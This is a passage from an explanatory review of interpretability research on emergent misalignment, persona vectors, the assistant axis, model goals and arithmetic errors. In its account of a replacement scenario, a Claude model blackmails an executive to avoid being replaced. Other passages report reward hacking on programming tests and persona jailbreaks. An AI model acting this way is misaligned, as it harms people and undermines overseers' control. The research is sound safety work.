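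The toxic persona accounts for only part of the misbehaviour, and "an evil persona" is a convenient summary of what seems to be a collection of characters and tones. Adding the toxic persona latent made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas a latent for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Several of the ten latents concern sarcasm, and none of them on its own reproduced the mixture of bad behaviours in any fine-tuned model. Vetter and colleagues saw similar variety in Gemma 2. One latent made the model say it wanted the whole world to worship it, another made it lay down rules for how men and women should behave, and a third made it write speeches for a mass movement.

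The latent distinguished misaligned models from well-behaved ones without a single error. The team had selected it partly because its activation rose in nine of the misaligned models, so its success on those was to be expected. Its success on the models trained on subtly wrong advice is better evidence, because those models played no part in the ranking.

The team also mixed good and bad training data in different proportions. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the data was bad for health advice, and 75% for code. The latent was already more active at 5%, when the models still scored zero for misalignment. Wang and colleagues suggest using it as an early warning. However, the models that became misaligned were not the 5% models at a later stage, but separate models trained on more bad data. The latent detected bad training data, and whether a developer should treat that as a warning or a false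 alarm depends on what happens to the model next.

Another model, which had learned to cheat on programming tests, also scored zero on the main test and showed raised activation of the latent. Further tests found that it was more deceptive than a comparable model that had not learned to cheat. This suggests that the latent can reveal misalignment that the main test misses.

The latent also helps in judging the repair. When the team repaired the insecure-code model with correct health advice, the toxic persona latent stayed above its original level. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully gone away after 180 steps of training on secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports an almost immediate repair at first, but traces most of it to a difference in answer length between the two datasets. Once the lengths matched, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment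 and realignment. Nobody has shown that length explains the repair of GPT-4o, but a fast repair is not good evidence that the training has undone what went wrong.

### The helpful-assistant latent

Wang and colleagues had studied latents that became more active after fine-tuning. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* used the same method on the 1,000 latents whose activity had dropped the most, to test whether turning them back up would reduce a misaligned model's bad behavior.

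Steering with several of the latents whose activation had fallen repaired the misaligned models. The best was the one that had fallen most, which brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. Every other latent that repaired the models also made them less coherent. Among web pages, this latent is most active on instructional and consumer advice. In chats, it peaks at the marker that opens the assistant's reply, where it is more active than any other latent. When OpenAI turned it up, answers became clear, neutral and practical, and when they turned it down, answers became whimsical and abstract. They named it the "assistant persona". Work on persona vectors and the "assistant axis" studies the same default character with different methods.

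Adding the toxic persona latent causes misalignment and subtracting it reduces misalignment, but many of the latents that best realigned a misaligned model did little harm when OpenAI subtracted them from an aligned one. OpenAI infers that the toxic persona drives misalignment while the assistant latents protect against it. If so, the bad data both strengthens the nasty characters and weakens the default one.

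That inference relies heavily on suppression, which is weaker evidence because steering a model towards neutral, practical prose would lower its misalignment score whatever had raised it. One of the ten latents that worked best responds to grief-stricken news reports, which have no obvious connection to the helpful assistant. Vetter and colleagues found a latent in Llama 3.1 that matches the assistant more closely. It responds to statements about the assistant's role, and turning it up cut misalignment after training on bad medical advice from 23% to under 2%. They also found that, in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the latent that was best at producing misalignment did not consistently remove it from models trained on different kinds of bad advice.

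### What two snapshots leave out

Researchers using model diffing need to know roughly what they are looking for. Wang and colleagues ranked and steered latents on prompts that they already knew would bring out malicious answers. As a check, they redid the ranking with only the fine-tuning examples, as an auditor with no suspicions might. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th and the three main sarcasm latents were also in the top 100, so someone reading down the list could have found them. But steering still required a way to measure the bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that theirs was an easy case, with brief training and an obvious fault.

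The choice of dictionary limits the findings too. An autoencoder trained on the base model can describe later changes only in terms of directions it learned from that model. Vetter and colleagues note that such a comparison shows which existing features became stronger or weaker but cannot reveal features that form during fine-tuning. The method therefore makes it much easier to conclude that fine-tuning amplified something the model already had than that it created something new.

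Steering partly answers this objection, because the toxic persona direction makes the original GPT-4o misaligned without any bad training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) goes further by extracting its persona directions before any misaligned model exists. A feature that researchers have already isolated is a better candidate for a cause than one they first notice in a misaligned model, which might only reflect what the bad training changed. The paper also strengthens the causal case by testing random directions for comparison.

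Neither snapshot shows how training changed the model from one state to the other or where the characters came from, but the explanation Wang and colleagues propose is mostly about those two things.

### The persona explanation, premise by premise

On this explanation, narrow bad data strengthens nasty characters from pre-training because such characters are more likely to give bad advice. A strengthened character then behaves as it would anywhere, including in conversations about money or politics. In a simplified form, one can write the model's behaviour as a weighted sum over characters:

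P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(character | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, character)

Suppose a model starts with a 99% weight on a helpful character and 1% on a nasty one. The helpful character writes insecure code 1% of the time and the nasty one 50% of the time. Each insecure example in the training data multiplies the odds in favour of the nasty character by 50. Two examples raise those odds from 1:99 to about 25:1, which gives the nasty character 96% of the weight. Real training adjusts billions of numbers in small steps and doesn't do this calculation, but the calculation shows how training on code could change a model's answers about everything else.

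The model must have learned the toxic persona during pre-training, since the autoencoder found it in the base model. To see what kind of text might have taught it, Vetter and colleagues took 23 latents that could cause misalignment in their four models and measured how active each was on a million web pages. The models' training data is secret, so the pages came from an open collection of similar material.

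Steering with Gemma 3's strongest latent raised misalignment to 62%, and the pages that activated it most strongly were largely about villains. Other latents were most active on stories of domination and control, or on first-person accounts of abuse. The sarcasm latents were active on mockery of any subject, much of it in blogs and opinion pieces. This is what one would expect if models learn nasty characters from ordinary web text. But a page can activate a latent without having helped create it. The direct test would be to pre-train a model without such pages, which the team could not afford.

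**Narrow bad data makes a nasty character more likely.** Wang and colleagues tested this quite directly. Fine-tuning on example answers works by reducing a quantity known as the loss:

L = −Σ log P(token | all the text before it)

The loss is summed over the tokens of the example answer, and a lower loss means that the model assigns the answer a higher probability. The team added the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o, without further training, and measured the loss on each of their datasets. It fell on every set of wrong advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Training could therefore make wrong advice more likely by strengthening this latent alone. The experiment tested a prediction that could have failed, but it does not establish that training worked this way.

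Vetter and colleagues tested the idea that villainous text strengthens villainous characters by fine-tuning on human-written web pages. For each of three persona latents, they selected 1,000 suitable pages from those that activated it most, had one model write a user prompt that each page could answer, and had another clean up the page while keeping its content and tone. Misalignment never rose above 4.6%, and in that case nearly a third of the answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o mini used the same pages only as inspiration for new questions and answers, misalignment in Gemma 3 reached 10.4%, with under 10% of answers incoherent. Pairs based on randomly chosen pages produced 4.0%. The villainous content therefore contributes to misalignment, but only after a language model has rewritten it as something an assistant might say.

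Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on human-written material, including vulnerable code and wrong answers to maths problems. The model gave malicious answers mainly when it was also becoming incoherent, and harmless human-written data had nearly the same effect as flawed data. The activation of the toxic persona latent barely changed.

These failures are compatible with the persona explanation, because a model can assign a high probability to a villain's speech in a story without changing which character it plays when it answers a user. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning ties an existing character to the assistant's role, and that synthetic answers do this efficiently because they already sound like the assistant. The prompt-and-reply layout alone cannot be enough, because the cleaned-up web pages had it too. But the team has not separated the effect of writing a proper answer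 from the effect of phrasing typical of language models. Nobody has yet made the obvious comparison, which is to have people write villainous answers to the same questions.

**The character generalises.** Steering supports this premise, since one direction affects answers on many subjects. The written reasoning of o3-mini also fits the premise. After reinforcement learning on bad advice, the model sometimes referred in its reasoning to a "bad boy persona" or to DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a jailbreak character. The strongest challenge comes from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which argues that fine-tuned models do not behave as though they had taken on a new character.

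They reasoned that a truly evil character should be evil everywhere, whereas ordinary learning should wear off as questions become less like the training data. They measured the difference between a prompt and the data as

d = 1 − cos(h, c)

where h is the original model's activation for the prompt and c is its average activation over the training prompts. They then fine-tuned models from several families on bad data and had a judge score their answers to 822 everyday prompts for evilness. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers became less evil as distance grew. The average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less evil. Before fine-tuning, it was close to zero.

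The relationship is real but weaker than the figure suggests. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, though many layers showed the pattern. Three of their four datasets consist of advice, and open-ended prompts lay closer to those datasets, so some of the effect may come from how open-ended a prompt is. That cannot explain the result for insecure code, where they found no strong link between open-endedness and closeness to the dataset. In a separate experiment, they rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Misalignment fell by about half on average, which counts against the view that only the implied character matters.

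For comparison, the team told unmodified models to be evil, or showed them eight evil answers to imitate. On average, evilness no longer fell with distance. Li and colleagues take this as proof that fine-tuning does something fundamentally different from giving a model an evil persona. But prompted personas vary too much between models to be a reliable baseline. In Olmo 3.1, an evil prompt gave a correlation of −0.66, almost identical to the −0.65 after fine-tuning, while in Gemma 3 it gave +0.69.

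These findings rule out a wholesale switch to an evil character. They are weaker evidence against the version in the formula above, where the weight on each character depends on the prompt. A model could lean towards an evil character when a question resembles its training data and towards the usual assistant otherwise. However, the persona explanation did not predict where the evil character would appear, while distance from the training data did. The team also found that adding random tokens to the end of a question could change the average evilness of the answers by more than 50 points out of 100, and a stable character should not be so sensitive to meaningless text.

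### Whether a general solution is simply easier to learn

Li and colleagues summarise a rival account, from Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), that does not involve characters. It holds that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. A model that learns to give bad medical advice could in principle become harmful only about medicine, but it would have to keep its good behaviour in every other field. On this account, training makes the model harmful in general because that is easier to learn than treating medicine differently from everything else.

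Earlier work by much the same group shows how little has to change. Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, a small addition to one of the model's tables of weights:

W' = W + baᵀ

The adapter measures how much of one direction, a, is present in its input and adds a proportional amount of another direction, b, to the output. This worked in models as small as half a billion weights, and the best of the resulting models gave coherent answers 99% of the time, up from 67% in earlier work. An adapter this simple should not be able to cause misalignment across medicine, money and politics unless something in the model already connects them.

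The two accounts therefore conflict much less than their proponents' emphasis suggests. One explains why training prefers a broad change to a narrow one, and the other explains what the broad change consists of. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* explicitly combines them, arguing that the general solution is easy to reach because pre-training has already built the characters it uses. Wang and colleagues make nearly the same point when they suggest that misalignment is "easy to specify".

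The two accounts differ on which behaviours should spread. If a general solution is easy only because it avoids drawing a boundary, there is no particular reason for a model that gives bad car advice to also become sarcastic or favour world domination. The persona account at least explains why these traits appear together, as they do in fictional villains. It also implies that changing what a model associates with a bad act should change how far the bad behaviour spreads. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes such a case at Anthropic, where MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. Documents in the style of pre-training text that broke the link between this cheating and bad behaviour eliminated the broader misalignment. An account based on ease alone can explain this result by adding that ease depends on what the model has already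 learned, but it then includes most of the persona account.

A third possibility is that the bad data damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, gave questionnaires to models before and after insecure-code training. The misaligned models' answers drifted towards the top of the scale, unlike the structured answers the original models gave when asked to play toxic characters. This fits poorly with the idea that fine-tuning just selects a malicious character and leaves the others intact. Costa and Vicente propose fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to preserve its original answers in the voices of other characters. If the assistant still turned malicious while the other characters stayed intact, this would show that a model can shift towards a malicious character without losing its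 ability to keep characters apart.

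## Exploratory studies of model character and goals

Researchers devised the persona explanation to account for one training failure, and it may not explain anything else. But if models learn a set of characters in pre-training, ordinary chat models that were never trained on bad advice should also show traces of them. Several teams have looked for these traces, often without trying to fix a particular fault.

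### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues wanted a way to find the direction for any character trait that someone can describe in words. Their method, in *Persona Vectors* (2025), begins with a short description of a trait such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. From this description, a language model writes instructions to show the trait, instructions to avoid it, and questions that give the trait a chance to appear. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and the persona vector is

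v = (average on answers that show the trait) − (average on answers that do not)

This is the difference in means again, except that the averages cover the tokens of the answer rather than those just before it.

A developer can monitor a model by measuring how far its activations lie along v, and can screen training data the same way. If a dataset's answers lie much further along v than the model's own answers would, training on the dataset will probably strengthen the trait.

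Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, in which the developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning. If the training data rewards sycophantic answers, for example, the vector already supplies the sycophancy, so there is less pressure on the weights to change in that direction. The developer stops adding the vector once training ends, and the model should then be less sycophantic than it would have been after ordinary fine-tuning.

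*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested how well this works. Fine-tuning on data that displayed a trait raised the trait's measured level from 4–34% to 89–100%. Preventative steering offset only part of this increase, but the answers stayed coherent. Ordinary steering against the trait brought it below 6%, usually with coherence above 89%. The exception was Llama, where steering against hallucination (making things up) cut coherence to 40%. These figures don't show which method is better, because ordinary steering was applied to the original models, which had much less of the trait to remove. Steering on a trait also changed safety test scores, mostly improving them, which suggests that the vectors are partly entangled with refusal.

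*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) argues that a model's traits cannot all be adjusted independently. Some traits come naturally to a model, others appear only with steering, and the standard procedure fails altogether on some. When the researchers combined traits in pairs, the traits interfered destructively only if both needed steering. In one case where the procedure failed to extract a direction, the researchers recovered it by using the vector from a related fine-tuned version of the model. Failure to find a persona vector is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the trait, since the model may have the trait but not display it on request.

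The most general finding about persona vectors is that the same vectors are involved whether a trait comes from an instruction, from examples in the conversation or from fine-tuning (summarised in Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*). A model prompted to act as a villain therefore has something in common internally with one that fine-tuning made villainous by accident. The "evil" vector also breaks down into sparse-autoencoder latents for concepts such as psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which are active on ordinary pre-training text. So "evil" may be a combination of familiar concepts, much as the misaligned GPT-4o seemed to draw on several nasty characters, not only the toxic persona.

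### The assistant axis

Researchers can compute a persona vector for almost any trait, so the vectors cannot show which differences between characters matter most inside the model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) approached this question by collecting many characters and looking at how they vary.

The researchers had three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, including an editor, a gamer, an oracle and a hive. Each role had five system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. A second model classified each answer as full role-play, partial role-play in which the model still identified as an AI, or no role-play. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of the answers,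 separately for full and partial role-play, which produced 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular line along which it varies next most, and so on. Bards, ghosts and leviathans lay towards one end of the first line, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other. The models' ordinary answers, given without a role, were almost at the consultants' end of this line, but well inside the range of the roles on the next nine.

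The roles' positions along the first line were very similar across the three models, with correlations above 0.92. By the third line, Gemma had almost nothing in common with the other two. The models therefore seem to share the contrast between the Assistant and the other roles, but not a whole map of personality.

For their experiments, Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis more simply:

a = (average on the default Assistant's answers) − (average of the vectors for fully played roles)

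At the middle layer, its cosine similarity to the first component was above 0.71 in every model.

The design probably favoured this result to some extent, because the partial role-play vectors came from answers in which the model still called itself an AI. The data therefore already contained a contrast between the Assistant and other characters. A second run with 240 traits instead of roles makes the finding harder to dismiss as an artefact, because its first component ran from traits such as "conscientious" and "calm" to ones such as "flippant" and "bitter". Still, the components of persona space explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat answers. Much of the rest presumably reflects what the answers are about.

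Steering helps show what the axis represents. The team told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from. It normally named the laboratory that developed it, but when steered away from the Assistant, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose, especially in Llama and Gemma.

The team also added the axis from chat models to the Gemma and Llama base models, then had them continue openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant made the continuations describe therapists, consultants and similar helpers more often, and a religious purpose less often. This is good evidence that the default character draws on human characters from pre-training. OpenAI had reached a similar view by using a different method to study a misaligned version of GPT-4o.

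### Drift and capping

To see whether a model stays in character, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models being tested stayed within the Assistant's usual range during coding and writing help, but moved far towards the other end of the axis in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three models tested, whichever model played the user.

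Most of the drift seems to be a response to the latest message rather than a gradual slide. The team could predict much of the variation in where a reply would fall on the axis from the content of the user's preceding message alone (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction), but very little of the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model near the Assistant's end, and in one conversation they brought it back after a jailbreak had moved it away.

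Position on the axis also predicts harm only moderately. The team gave models a role in the first turn and a harmful question in the second, and the position in the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers at between 0.39 and 0.52. Models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, although the two roles are about equally far from the Assistant. Distance from the Assistant seems to make bad characters available without determining which character the model adopts.

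The team's remedy was activation capping, which sets a floor on how far an activation may move from the Assistant. With the axis scaled to length one, as â, the rule is

h' = h − min(â·h − τ, 0) â

where h is the activation and τ is the floor. Suppose h = (2, 1) and â = (0.6, 0.8), so that the component along the axis is 2. If τ is 3, the minimum is −1, and h' = (2, 1) + (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 1.8), whose component is 3. If τ is 1, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Steering would move both activations, whereas capping only corrects the ones that have fallen below the floor.

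Lu and colleagues set the floor at roughly the Assistant's typical value and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it on jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful character. Without this capping, the jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time across the three target models, compared with at most 4.5% when the same harmful questions were asked without a jailbreak. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

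The team chose the layers and the floor by their results on these same tests, so the trade-off may look a little better than it would on new ones. The tests also left out fiction and role-play, where the model is meant to leave the Assistant's voice and capping seems most likely to do damage. The evidence that capping helps with drift comes from a few replayed conversations. In one, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognised the user's distress and suggested seeking support from other people.

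### A result that came before its use

According to Google DeepMind, this project began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", and the team spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before noticing that the first principal component looked like an assistant vector. The team then came up with its first practical, testable questions, such as whether keeping a model near the Assistant would make it harder to jailbreak without making it less capable. Google DeepMind suspects the project might have gone nowhere if the team had insisted on such a test from the start.

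The assistant-axis work isn't applied interpretability by a strict definition, since no particular misbehaviour prompted it. It counts only if the term also covers what Google DeepMind calls pragmatic work, in which researchers may follow their curiosity so long as they eventually check their ideas against an objective task. Neel Nanda, who leads the team there, says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that even his own group doesn't now do applied interpretability, because it still makes room for curiosity. His group does aim to look for an objective check after about two weeks, far sooner than the assistant-axis team found one.

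The assistant axis therefore can't be credited to starting from a practical problem. The later steering and capping experiments provided evidence that the first component affects what a model does. Without them, it would be only a suggestive pattern in a set of role vectors. The toxic persona latent, however, did come from studying a fault, so the two kinds of project have reached overlapping conclusions from different starting points.

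### The Assistant as a character

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic have developed these findings into a general account, though they do not claim the idea is original. On this account, a model learns characters in pre-training, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict how training on a given answer will change a model, researchers would therefore ask what sort of character would give that answer.

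This helps explain why a model does not become broadly misaligned when researchers train it on insecure code but rewrite the prompts so that the user explicitly asks for insecure code. In the simplified calculation earlier, each insecure answer multiplied the odds of the nasty character by 50. But when the user asks for insecure code, a helpful character and a nasty one might both write it 90% of the time, so the odds do not change.

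More direct evidence comes from changing the pre-training data. Tice and colleagues (2026), cited by Marks and colleagues, included more descriptions of AI systems behaving badly, or more of them behaving well, and the resulting assistants behaved correspondingly worse or better. This is close to the test that the researchers who traced misalignment latents to web pages lacked the resources to run, but it measured behaviour and does not identify what changed inside the models.

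The account also predicts that the Assistant shares its internal machinery with other characters. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found this for emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories in which characters feel one of 171 emotions, and computed a vector for each emotion by averaging activations over its stories and subtracting the average across all emotions. These vectors, derived from stories about fictional people, also influenced what the model did as the Assistant.

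The same study gives some reason to doubt that the character has lasting inner states. The vectors mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the text at that moment, and the model used similar ones for any current speaker, whether it was the user, the Assistant or an unnamed person. A probe built to detect a lasting, hidden emotional state worked on its own dataset but picked out passages with little emotional content elsewhere. Together with Lu and colleagues' finding about drift, these results suggest that the model may largely reconstruct the character from the conversation as it goes along, rather than carry it forward as a fixed internal state.

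The account is difficult to refute, which is a weakness. Marks and colleagues accept that behaviour very unlike any human or fictional character would count against it. They then discuss several such cases, including a model that contradicts itself about whether 3 + 5 = 8 and models that can be tricked into compliance by strings of near-gibberish. In each case they suggest that the model is trying to simulate the Assistant and failing. That may be right, but the account can explain awkward behaviour in general this way. It would also treat the finding that random tokens can sharply change how evil a fine-tuned model's answers are as a failed simulation.

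Marks and colleagues also acknowledge that features a model keeps from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features it acquires later. If so, researchers would mostly find the pre-training features and overestimate how much the Assistant owes to existing characters. Researchers have found some features specific to chat models, which made up under 1% of the total in one study. The supporting papers are also not fully independent of one another, since Jack Lindsey co-wrote *Persona Vectors*, *The Assistant Axis*, *The Persona Selection Model* and the emotion study.

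### Traits, roles and goals

Researchers have learned a good deal about models' character from this work, but much less about their goals. A trait is a tendency in how a model acts, such as flattering people. A role is whom the model writes as, such as a pirate or an information broker. A goal is an outcome the model pursues by different means, trying another if one is blocked. These can vary independently. A model may flatter people without trying to achieve anything by it, and two models in the same role could have different goals. Persona vectors measure traits, and the assistant axis measures how far a model has moved from its default role, but neither identifies an outcome the model is pursuing.

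Asking a model about its goals is not a reliable alternative. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, then let the model continue. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. The researchers think it extremely unlikely that training gave Claude such a goal. The model seems to have written what an AI character with a secret goal would say.

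There is limited evidence from inside models. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) studied models as they wrote multi-step programs. For example, implementing merge sort, a standard way to sort a list, involves several sub-goals that each take many tokens to complete. The researchers found attention heads whose output encodes the upcoming sub-goal. This encoding could trigger the same step in a different programming language, where that step required different tokens. This meets part of the definition above, because the encoding specifies what to accomplish but not how. The researchers could also translate the heads' output into words. These descriptions were informative outside programming too, including about the intentions of a misaligned model.

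*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined a model that had to reach a target square on a grid. The researchers used probes, small classifiers trained to read information from activations, to recover a rough map showing approximately where the model and its target were. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. The encoding was non-linear, so a single direction of the kind used for refusal or personas would not have captured it. The paper also states that no established method exists for attributing goals to such systems.

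Researchers did not use special training to give these models an objective, but each task supplied one, such as a step in a sorting program or a square on a grid. Such goals are very different from an aim that a model pursues across many tasks without being given it. An aim of that kind matters most for the idea of a model with hidden intentions, and researchers do not seem to have isolated one in a model that was not deliberately trained to have it.

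Studies of preferences come somewhat closer to studying goals. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between every pair of 64 activities, then used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, that would raise an activity's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 77%. But the choices were hypothetical, and adding the vector may simply have made the activity sound nicer.

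They also tested a scenario in which the model, acting as a company's email assistant, learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and the same amount of "calm" reduced it to zero. A large amount of the anger vector led the model to expose the affair to the whole company, which lost it the leverage it needed to avoid being replaced. This suggests that the emotion vectors affect how readily the model takes drastic action, rather than strengthening a goal of survival. The experiment doesn't show whether the model has any stable goal that the action serves.

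If models do have such aims, the aims may not belong to the Assistant. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to keep users engaged, which learns to switch to whichever character holds the user's attention. No single character wants to maximise engagement, but the system as a whole does, so someone who studied only the characters would miss the goal. One of their experiments shows that preferences can at least affect text outside the Assistant's own replies. They wrote a user's message saying that a coin flip would decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one it dislikes, and had the model complete the user's sentence. It chose the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Over many variants of the experiment, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Chat training had therefore changed what the model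 predicts even when it is not writing as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues do not think the result settles whether the Assistant's traits carry over into other text or the model has acquired preferences of its own.

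## Diagnosing arithmetic and number-comparison errors

Arithmetic is easier to study than a model's goals, partly because every sum has one correct answer, whereas nobody can check a description of those goals against a known answer. Researchers can also change the numbers one at a time to see when a model goes wrong. If applied work can lead from a single error to a general account of how models compute something, it should be able to do so with arithmetic.

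### Bible verses and 9.11

In 2024, language models were well known for wrongly saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Meng, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce investigated this error in a Llama model with *Monitor* (2024), a tool they had built for looking inside the model. They explained the error in terms of neurons, the individual units of an MLP. For each token, a neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation on that token.

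Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has more than 450,000 neurons, too many to inspect by hand, so Choi, Huang and colleagues trained a language model to write a short description of each one (*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, 2024). The descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures.

To find out which neurons mattered for a particular answer, the lab used attribution. This technique estimates each neuron's contribution to an output, usually with a formula like this:

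contribution ≈ (change in the neuron's activation) × (sensitivity of the output to that neuron)

A computer can work out the sensitivities of all the neurons at once, so researchers don't have to switch them off one by one, but the result is only an approximation.

Attribution linked the wrong answer to neurons whose descriptions mentioned Bible verses, dates and gravity. The verses and dates make sense in hindsight, because verse 9:11 comes after 9:8 and 11 September comes after 8 September. When Transluce switched off the Bible-verse neurons, the model's accuracy on number comparisons rose by 21 percentage points.

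The repair is good evidence that these neurons contributed to the error, but it doesn't establish what they represent. Like Bible verses, section headings, software versions and legal clauses are numbered so that 9.11 follows 9.8. A neuron that responds to all such numbering could easily get a label about the Bible if verses dominated the passages used to describe it, and switching it off would help just as much. One could test this by asking the model whether software version 9.8 or 9.11 is newer. If the neurons represent this kind of numbering in general, switching them off should make the model worse at this question.

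The gravity neurons fit this explanation less well. Gravitational acceleration is about 9.8 metres per second squared, which explains why these neurons would be active, but not why the model would treat 9.11 as the larger number.

Accuracy can also rise because a model's bias has shifted. Suppose switching off the neurons merely made the model pick whichever number has fewer digits as the larger. It would get 9.8 and 9.11 right but start getting 9.8 and 9.91 wrong. A gain in accuracy shows better comparison only if the test contains enough pairs of both kinds.

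A reader's comment on *Introducing Transluce*, the lab's launch announcement, describes a similar repair. Llama had said that there were no Rs in "berry". The reader found active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the reader suppressed them, Llama correctly counted two. This is one anecdote about one word, but together with the 9.11 case it suggests the hypothesis that, in models generally, an irrelevant meaning of an ambiguous string can interfere with a simple task.

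### The same error in the attention heads

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) diagnoses the same error in the same model differently. Llama reportedly answered wrongly every time when the question used "Q:" and "A:" labels, and correctly every time in a plainer format. Copying the attention heads' output from a successful run into a failing one corrected the answer at layer 10 but not at the adjacent layers. Any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads were reportedly enough, while seven always failed, and odd-numbered heads never worked.

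That would be remarkable, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary and nothing in the architecture distinguishes even heads from odd ones. But the paper is inconsistent about several of its central results. In the main text, the "Q:" and "A:" layout is the one that always fails, but in an appendix it is the one that always succeeds. A figure shows single even heads repairing the error every time, while a table lists a success rate of zero for a single head. The text reports that the repair worked for 80% of the number pairs tested, but Sandoval tested five pairs, found the error in two, and repaired it in one.

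Sandoval's statistics are also weak. The paper reports 1,000 successes out of 1,000, but these trials repeated one prompt at temperature zero, where a model always chooses its most probable token, so they are effectively one trial. In a comparison of other models, Sandoval ran each model ten times and reported error rates such as 95% and 25%, which ten runs cannot produce.

The claim about even and odd heads therefore deserves little weight unless someone else reproduces it. It is more plausible that the format of the question can determine whether the model makes the error. That would fit Transluce's diagnosis, since attention could bring in the cue that a number is a verse or a section heading, and the neurons could then respond to it. If so, researchers could repair the error in either place, and neither would be the sole cause.

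*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) found that attention heads were a poor target for correcting another kind of mistake, wrong signs in mathematical answers such as determinants. Intervening on the best single head had less than 7% of the effect of intervening on several MLPs together, and it corrected no answers. In the Qwen model, not even a whole attention layer carried the wrong sign.

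Sandoval also draws a simpler explanation of the 9.11 error from work by Levy and Geva, who found evidence that models represent numbers digit by digit rather than by value. Such a model might compare 11 with 8 even if associations with the Bible played no part. Knowing how models handle numbers when they answer correctly would help in choosing between these diagnoses.

### A bag of heuristics

The most detailed study of this is *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024, presented at ICLR 2025). The researchers asked whether models do arithmetic with a general algorithm, like the column method children learn, or memorise answers. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. None had received extra training in arithmetic.

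The team gave each model short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and kept only those it answered correctly. They then looked for the circuit with activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with the one it had on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If the component matters, the answer should move away from 158 and towards 38. They measured its effect as

E = ½ × [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r) ]

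Here r is the correct answer, r′ is the answer to the other prompt, and P and P* are the probabilities before and after the replacement. Suppose patching one MLP halves the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and doubles that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.02. Both terms in the brackets are then 1, so E is 1. If patching a component changes neither probability, E is 0.

Only a few attention heads had much effect, and each copied one number or the operator to the last position in the prompt. MLPs in the middle and later layers accounted for most of the remaining effect. In Llama 3 8B, the team could read the correct answer from the activations only at that last position, and only from about halfway through the layers.

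With everything outside it replaced by average activations, the circuit retained 96% of the model's performance, measured by how high the correct answer scored relative to the model's top choice. This shows where the calculation happens but not how, since the figure would be just as high if the circuit used the column method.

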